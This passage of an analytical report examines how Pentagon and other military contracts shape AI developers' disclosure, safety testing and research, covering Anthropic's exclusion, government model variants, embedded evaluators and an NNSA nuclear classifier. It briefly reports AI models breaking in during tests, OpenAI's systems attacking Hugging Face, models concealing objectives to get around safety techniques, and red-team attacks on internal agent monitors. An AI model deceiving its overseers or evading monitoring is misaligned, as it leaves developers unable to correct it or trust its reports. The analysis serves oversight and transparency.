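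The ruling may also discourage developers from explaining how they train their models. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, which it calls a constitution, on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. In describing Anthropic's restrictions, Katsas quoted Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, on how this training gives Claude its values. After reading the opinion, company lawyers might well advise developers to say less about their training. It is too early to know whether the ruling will change how developers train their models or what they publish, and the full court may still overturn it.

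In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. The timing alone does not show that the defense relationship caused the revision. Lin's detailed account of the negotiations does not mention the policy, and the Pentagon's demands concerned what customers could do with Claude, not how Anthropic tests or releases its models.

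### The contract and the cost of losing it

Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told Lin that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. Most of the money at risk came from other customers, including companies that also worked for the military and federal agencies uninvolved in the dispute.

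More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the February announcements. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched its Food and Drug Administration work to a competitor's model.

Anthropic made the estimate itself while asking a court for help, which gave it a reason to emphasize its losses. The estimate also assumed that all the penalties would take full effect, including the ban on contractors' private business with the company, which Lin blocked within a month. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force, and Anthropic still reached annualized revenue of about $81 billion by the end of October. The company can evidently survive the narrower exclusion, though it might have grown faster without it and some customers may still leave. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*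 advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

The loss estimate matters more to the other developers than the value of the agreement. Their Pentagon contracts are small enough to give up, but a designation could scare away customers who account for far more of their revenue. Developers negotiating with the Pentagon today know about this risk, which Anthropic could not have known about when it signed its $200 million agreement in July 2025.

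### Evidence that the dispute silenced others

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief with Lin's court in support of Anthropic. They warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and how it could cause a catastrophe if misused. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar penalties without any "findings or process".

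The employees predicted that others would keep quiet, but they spoke out themselves by signing the brief, and Anthropic kept criticizing the government. The legal test is whether the government's conduct would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, so Lin did not need proof that anyone had fallen silent. The government did not dispute that its conduct would have this effect.

Google employees' signatures on a brief supporting Anthropic reportedly added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google, which suggests that the fear was reasonable. An AI researcher who hears of this may decide that speaking up about military use could lose their employer a contract. If researchers keep quiet for that reason, there will usually be no record of it.

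## What AI developers publish about their military work

Developers issue a system card, or safety report, with most of their major civilian models, but none of the four companies appears to have published one for a government model. The Pentagon may be partly responsible, but the developers were already withholding a lot of information for commercial reasons.

### Commercial secrecy came first

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and design, its training data and method, and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. It banned military use of its models at the time, so a defense contract is an unlikely explanation for the omissions.

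Google took longer to restrict what it published. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months to keep its edge over competitors. Google had stopped ruling out weapons work two months earlier, but it did not sign its contract with the Pentagon until July.

Developers have sometimes published safety reports late even for civilian models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing its safety report. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. A late or missing report on a government model could therefore result from ordinary carelessness.

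Anthropic's exclusion by the Pentagon allows a rough test of whether military secrecy was the main limit on what the company published. If it was, Anthropic should have become more open after March 2026. But in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic applied this commercial reason to evidence about safety as well as to methods.

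Defense work therefore explains little of the secrecy about training methods. System cards are a better place to look for the influence of defense work, because developers kept publishing them while disclosing less about their methods. The GPT-4 report itself included a long system card.

### No system cards for government models

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refused less when working with classified information and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. It did not publish the results, though it normally publishes a system card for an ordinary Claude model, which can run to more than a hundred pages. OpenAI does not seem to have published separate tests of ChatGPT Mil either.

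A civilian system card can reasonably cover the government model too if the two are the same model with different instructions. But Claude Gov apparently refuses fewer requests than the civilian model, and refusals are one of the main things a system card measures. Readers of the civilian card cannot tell which additional requests the government model accepts.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed break-ins by their models during tests, but neither has published a similar incident report about a military use. The companies may not always know what happened. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the American strike on an Iranian school, he said he did not know.

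His answer is believable, because Anthropic cannot see what Claude Gov's users ask. OpenAI may learn more, because it has engineers with clearances working alongside military users, but those engineers could not publish a classified incident without permission. Commercial developers usually choose which of their failures to disclose, but the customer makes much of that choice when the model runs on a classified network.

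### Contract terms that took a lawsuit

The companies also published little about what they had agreed to do. In 2025 Google described its deal in general terms, such as delivering AI "at scale" with "proven technology". The public learned the details only through a lawsuit The Intercept brought under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Anthropic, Google and xAI still would not answer questions about their contracts. OpenAI has been somewhat more open. It published parts of its February 2026 agreement, but the terms of its 2025 agreement came out through the same lawsuit.

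Some of this is normal business secrecy, since companies rarely publish their contracts with banks or hospitals either. The public has a stronger claim to know what its government buys, but the Freedom of Information Act lets officials withhold confidential business information as well as military secrets, as the Pentagon did here. Disclosure is even harder under contracts called other transaction agreements, because federal law exempts a company's proposal, and technical information it submits in confidence, from disclosure under the Act for five years.

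### What the embedded evaluators can see

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have been getting more access to the developers. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Sam Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI in September, after OpenAI's AI systems attacked the company Hugging Face. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

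The terms differ a good deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the arrangement at Anthropic. The main accounts for OpenAI are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms for all four groups.

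| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
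| METR, at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including records of misbehavior | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests, over six weeks | No results about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

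Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

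Despite these limits, the evaluators can publicly disagree with a developer. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

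It is unclear whether any of these evaluators can examine a government model. OpenAI said that the first assessments would focus on models "during training and internal use". Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil run on government systems, so assessments with a similar focus would not cover how the military uses them. If a military model comes from the same training run as a civilian one, a fault that METR finds in that run could affect both. But METR would miss any later training for military users and any filter that engineers loosened for them.

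Transluce can publish results only about released models, and a model that OpenAI supplies only to the government might not count as one. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management would still read them. Evaluators would also need security clearances and the Pentagon's permission to examine a model on a classified network. By December 15, Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, and that proposal would be a good opportunity to ask for the clearances and permission.

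No title on METR's list of its publications since 2023 names a government model. The list includes two tests of the systems developers use to monitor AI agents inside their own companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses. In October one employee each from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI, also successfully. OpenAI relies on similar monitoring to enforce its red lines on the Pentagon's networks, but no outside group has reported testing it there.

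xAI has been the least open to this kind of review. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta took part in an earlier METR exercise, which produced the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but xAI did not. The exercise ran from February 16 to March 16, the weeks in which OpenAI signed its classified agreement and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. It covered the risks of AI agents that the developers used themselves, not the models they were supplying to the military.

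### The nuclear classifier

Classified government knowledge can also make a civilian model safer. Anthropic does not want Claude to help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but much of the information needed to tell a dangerous question from a physics student's homework is classified. Anthropic asked for help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The agency has tested Claude models for nuclear risks since 2024.

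In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA experts drew up a list of warning signs in a form they could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on several hundred made-up prompts. It sorted about 96 percent of them correctly, catching 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and flagging none of the harmless ones. Anthropic then began using it on real conversations with Claude.

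Anthropic published these scores but withheld the list of warning signs. It also does not publish the results of the NNSA's own tests of Claude. Its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 explains that the agency gives even Anthropic only general measures and guidance. Anthropic therefore has to take some of the government's conclusions on trust, and the public has to rely on both Anthropic and the government.

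The published scores leave some uncertainty about how well the classifier works in practice. If the test included 100 harmless prompts and the classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about reactors or radiotherapy would produce about 30,000 false alarms. The classifier could also catch a smaller share of dangerous prompts in practice, because a determined person may word a request more cleverly than the testers did. Outside researchers would need to see the prompts to judge how hard the test was.

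Withholding the warning signs was still sensible, because anyone who had them could word a question to avoid detection. Anthropic was also more open about the classifier than IBM had been about the attack it had designed DES to resist. Anthropic announced that the classifier existed and offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so competitors could ask the NNSA for similar help.

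Anthropic's work with the NNSA is weak evidence about Pentagon contracts, because the agency was advising on a safeguard for the civilian Claude and did not need the model to do military work. A customer that wants fewer refusals has different reasons for keeping test results secret.

### Security and outside checks

The military has good reasons to keep some test results secret. If a system card revealed that a model often misread a certain kind of radar image, an enemy could exploit the weakness. Text hidden in a captured document can sometimes trick a model that reads it, and published results could show an enemy which tricks work. Even a detailed list of tests could reveal what the military plans to use the model for.

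But this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking developers' safety claims. Anthropic and OpenAI may be right about their government models, but outside researchers cannot repeat the companies' tests or look for cases they missed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments that others cannot inspect. Researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure whether an advanced model would try to escape human control. Cotra was writing about AI in general, but the problem is worse for a model on a classified network, where even the companies' own evaluators may be unable to examine it.

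A developer could say who tested a government model, what broad kinds of risk they tested for, and whether the company trained it to refuse fewer requests than the civilian version. These facts would help an enemy very little. Evaluators already have ways to write about evidence they cannot publish. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something Apollo's assessors learned from employees, and how that limits their conclusions. A developer could write a short system card for a government model in the same way, if the Pentagon agreed. It is not publicly known whether any of the four developers has asked.

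## How far military demand directs capability and safety research

Without system cards for government models, outsiders have to rely on product announcements, contract papers and users' accounts to work out what developers did for military customers. Some research and engineering clearly began because a defense or intelligence agency asked for it. Developers did much of the rest for civilians, and the military adopted it later.

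### Models tuned for government users

Claude Gov is the best-documented example. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built the models using direct feedback from its government customers. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the models could run on top secret networks. It also quoted Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, describing them as "custom-built". Anthropic listed four improvements, and civilian demand could explain some of them better than others.

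| Improvement in Claude Gov | Likely civilian demand |
|---|---|
| Fewer refusals with classified material | None for classified material, though civilians also dislike mistaken refusals |
| Better understanding of intelligence and defense documents | Little, apart from defense contractors |
| Better command of languages and dialects important to national security | Some, depending on the language |
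| Better interpretation of cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis | Strong, from security companies and large businesses |

The languages are the best sign that customers changed Anthropic's research. Engineers can often help a model handle unfamiliar documents by giving it instructions and examples, but to make it much better at a dialect with little text online, they would normally have to collect material and train the model on it. Anthropic did not name the languages or publish any scores, so it is unclear how much training this took.

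The Pentagon was using Claude Gov by March 2025, four months before it signed its prototype agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore cannot have used money from that agreement to start developing Claude Gov, although it may have hoped to win a similar agreement.

Less is publicly known about the other developers' work. OpenAI's contract papers refer to "Mission Models", but officials blacked out most of the details. ChatGPT Mil looks much closer to the civilian product. In its announcement, which Vincent quotes, the Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience".

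Putting a model on a restricted network takes substantial engineering, but much of it protects data and does not change the model's abilities. ChatGPT Mil and Grok had to meet the Pentagon's Impact Level 5 standard, which covers how a cloud service stores and processes sensitive unclassified data. Banks and hospitals also want AI that runs on computers they control, so a developer can often sell them the same work.

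It is unclear how much research xAI and OpenAI did after bidding in the Pentagon's drone contest.

Military data could have a larger effect on capability research. In the Department of War's January 2026 memo, Hegseth listed operational data from two decades of military and intelligence work among America's main advantages in AI. No civilian customer has data like this, and a model trained on it could learn tasks that no business needs. Hegseth ordered any office that refuses a data request from the CDAO to justify the refusal within seven days, but he did not specify whether commercial developers could train on the data.

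### Counting people, money and papers

None of the four developers appears to publish how many researchers work on its military products. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained allow OpenAI to send engineers to combatant commands but do not specify how many. The best staff figure for any of these companies is still from 2017, when at least 50 people at Google were working on Maven.

Each agreement's ceiling averages $100 million a year. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing power, that would pay for roughly 100 researchers, provided the company spent all of it on research. The roughly $2 million that the Pentagon committed to OpenAI at signing would pay for about two. A company could also spend its own money in the hope of larger orders.

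Counting papers would not help much in measuring how far military demand directs research, because a developer with no papers on military AI may have done no such research or may lack permission to publish it. Job advertisements would be useful only if they separated researchers from the engineers who install and support the product.

Even a good staff count may soon be less informative than it used to be. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 filing for a public share offering that its models increasingly perform its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A small team with a lot of computing power could therefore run a large military project. The computing power a developer uses for government work would be a better measure than the number of people.

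### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a competition for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. It narrowed 42 teams to seven for the final, according to *SoK* (2026), a research paper on the contest. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

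Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for using their models, or $50,000 per team, and provided technical support. This was a small contribution, since credits normally cost a developer less than their face value. None of the three was a finalist. The winning team had members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. The top three teams won a total of $8.5 million.

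DARPA's money therefore mainly directed outside researchers, who could build on models the developers already sold. The contest also had a partly civilian purpose. A federal health research agency helped run it, and the software was the kind that hospitals and other essential services rely on.

The developers may have learned something from helping the teams, but they would probably have built models that could find software flaws anyway, because the skill is close to ordinary programming. The contest had a clearer effect on who can afford this technology. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the contest's open-source tools are much cheaper to run than Claude Mythos or a similar tool from OpenAI.

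### What commercial demand explains

Civilian demand is enough to explain the work on coding agents and general reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released coding agents by July 2025, when the Pentagon announced that it wanted AI agents. Although the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, the company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

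Anthropic also needs AI that is better at coding and research for its own work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's main plan is to use AI to improve its AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this plan failed. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or 4,000 times the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. With these plans, Anthropic would work on coding and reasoning even without a military customer.

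The military often gets AI agent capabilities late. One American official who paid for Claude at home reported doing in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that military needs are not leading the development of AI agents.

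The Pentagon also replaced Claude fairly quickly. On September 10, about six months after the designation, Emil Michael told reporters that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. This suggests that Claude Gov's special training was not essential. But Michael had good reason to present the move as a success, and Anthropic's rivals may have tuned their own models for the same work.

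### Safety research the military could pay for

Armed forces need equipment that works, so they could be good customers for safety research. In the 1960s, the military's strict limits on failures made chip makers more careful. AI models are harder to test than chips because they have to handle situations nobody planned for. Someone familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations asked Axios whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behavior would be too risky.

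Testers would need about three million trials without failure, in conditions like real use, to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure is rarer than one in a million. The military can't run that many trials in realistic combat conditions, so it would need ways to understand why a model behaves as it does and predict when it will fail. Many safety researchers are also trying to develop these methods.

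DARPA has paid for some work of this kind. Its GARD program, announced in 2019, studied how to protect AI systems from inputs that attackers design to fool them. Researchers from IBM and Google contributed to free testing tools that the program released in 2021.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had "not accepted this offer". He gave no date, budget or research plan. He published the statement on February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline, when he had strong reason to make Anthropic look cooperative. The Pentagon may also have preferred to do this research with someone else, so its failure to accept is weak evidence that it did not care about reliability.

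The research would have served both safety and military capability, because a model that recognizes targets more reliably is less likely to kill civilians and also makes a more effective weapon. If the work had succeeded, it would have removed Anthropic's main technical objection to autonomous weapons. Amodei seems to have accepted this, since he wrote in the same statement that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

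Developers would have reasons to study safety even without defense contracts. Anthropic warned investors that a misaligned model could undermine the safety research that its models now help to do, and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

### Pressure for fewer refusals and faster delivery

The Pentagon's known requests to developers are mostly for more useful models, delivered sooner. OpenAI says it rejected wording that called for "minimal refusal rates," but even a request for fewer refusals can affect what researchers work on.

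Research on reducing refusals for military users can improve safety or weaken it. If a model gets better at telling legitimate requests from dangerous ones, it wrongly refuses less often and wrongly complies less often, and the developer can use the improvement in its civilian models too. If the developer simply makes the government version more compliant, the military gets fewer refusals but the model's judgment does not improve. Further training for one purpose can also weaken unrelated safeguards, so researchers have to repeat their safety tests afterwards, which takes time they could spend testing the civilian models.

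The pressure for speed has had less effect than Hegseth wanted. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived almost two months later, after what Defense One called "months of security testing".

Hegseth's 30-day target still leaves less time to test the changes a developer makes for military users, and outsiders know least about those tests.

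### Mistral and the French armed forces

France's leading AI developer, Mistral AI, has been fairly open about the subjects of its military research. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces says Mistral signed a first agreement with AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, in March 2025. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that a three-year contract with the ministry followed in December. Mistral said it would run its models on France's own infrastructure and fine-tune them on defense data (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*).

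Mistral has promised to fine-tune its models for a military customer, which means changing the finished models by training them further on a smaller set of examples. This promise is more specific than the "iterative refinement" in the Pentagon's agreements.

Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists the subjects of their joint research as multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), robotics, automation and embedded systems (computers inside other equipment). A drone with no connection to a data center may have to run its model on an embedded system.

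All four subjects have civilian uses, such as in factories and cars. Mistral had also announced a partnership with Helsing, a German military AI company, in February 2025, a month before its first agreement with the ministry. The French contract probably gave Mistral more data and encouragement for work that already interested it. But Mistral earns far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a contract of the same size would give the customer more influence over it.

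The ministry has AI suppliers besides Mistral. In December 2025 the French procurement agency gave Airbus a contract, worth up to €50 million, to add AI to weapons and to information, communication and cybersecurity systems (Airbus, 2025).

### What is known about Chinese developers

Much less is reliably known about how China's military influences the country's AI developers. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the developer Zhipu AI on a trade blacklist, saying its research helped modernize China's military. Zhipu disputed this. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. These lists reflect American officials' judgments about companies' ties and show little about what the companies' researchers do.

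There is better evidence that China's military uses civilian models. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military, but did not publish the evidence. Reuters reported that October that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had referred to DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek releases its model weights, so the military could adapt the models without the company's help.

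In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, although Meta's terms banned military use. The Chinese military did not direct Meta's research, so its use of DeepSeek does not show that it directs DeepSeek's research either.

### How much influence this adds up to

Military demand may have little influence on research because military and civilian needs overlap. Businesses want most of what the Pentagon wants, pay far more for it, and often get it first. The developers also prefer customers who leave the research to them. Bowne found that AI firms were attracted to flexible, collaborative contracts and disliked fixed requirements. Developers with these preferences will tend to sign agreements that do not specify what they must study.

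Even small defense contracts may have a large influence on a developer's research. A few people can decide what a government model will refuse, and their decision can affect everyone subjected to a military operation. A developer that loses the Pentagon as a customer can also lose civilian business. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, however the court cases end. A developer that fears such losses may drop a safeguard the Pentagon dislikes, even if the Pentagon pays it almost nothing.

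The available evidence may also understate the influence. Most user accounts of military AI concern GenAI.mil, which people use for paperwork that an ordinary chatbot can handle. Developers have more reason to build specialized abilities for intelligence analysis or combat planning, and they would do much of that work on classified networks.

Military demand has probably had little effect on the main research behind the general models. It has affected government versions more, and Anthropic, at least, added skills and reduced refusals in the versions for its government customers. The known pressure to loosen safeguards is stronger than the known demand for better ones, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much their safety research changed in response.

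### Data that would settle the question

Developers could release several kinds of data without describing any military operation.

| Data | What would suggest a small influence | What would suggest a large influence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for government-only training | A tiny share of the total | A growing share, with large separate training runs |
| The same tests on civilian and government models | Differences mainly on classified subjects | Different refusals and skills on many subjects |
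| Reasons for changes to the general model | Mostly civilian complaints and tests | Frequent failures on military tests |
| Safety researchers' time | Mostly on models that everyone uses | Many people moved to military versions |

The third row matters most to civilians because it would show whether military requests affect the models they use. A developer could report these reasons in broad categories and let an evaluator with a security clearance check them.

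Anthropic's exclusion also allows a test like the one the Air Force created when it stopped paying for OmegA and New Glenn. If Anthropic stopped improving Claude Gov's special language and intelligence skills after March 2026, that work probably depended on its defense customers, but if it continued, it may have had other reasons for the work. The test would be imperfect because the NSA reportedly began using Mythos after the exclusion, and Anthropic may hope to win back the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic could largely answer the question by publishing how much computing power it spent on government-only training before and after the exclusion.
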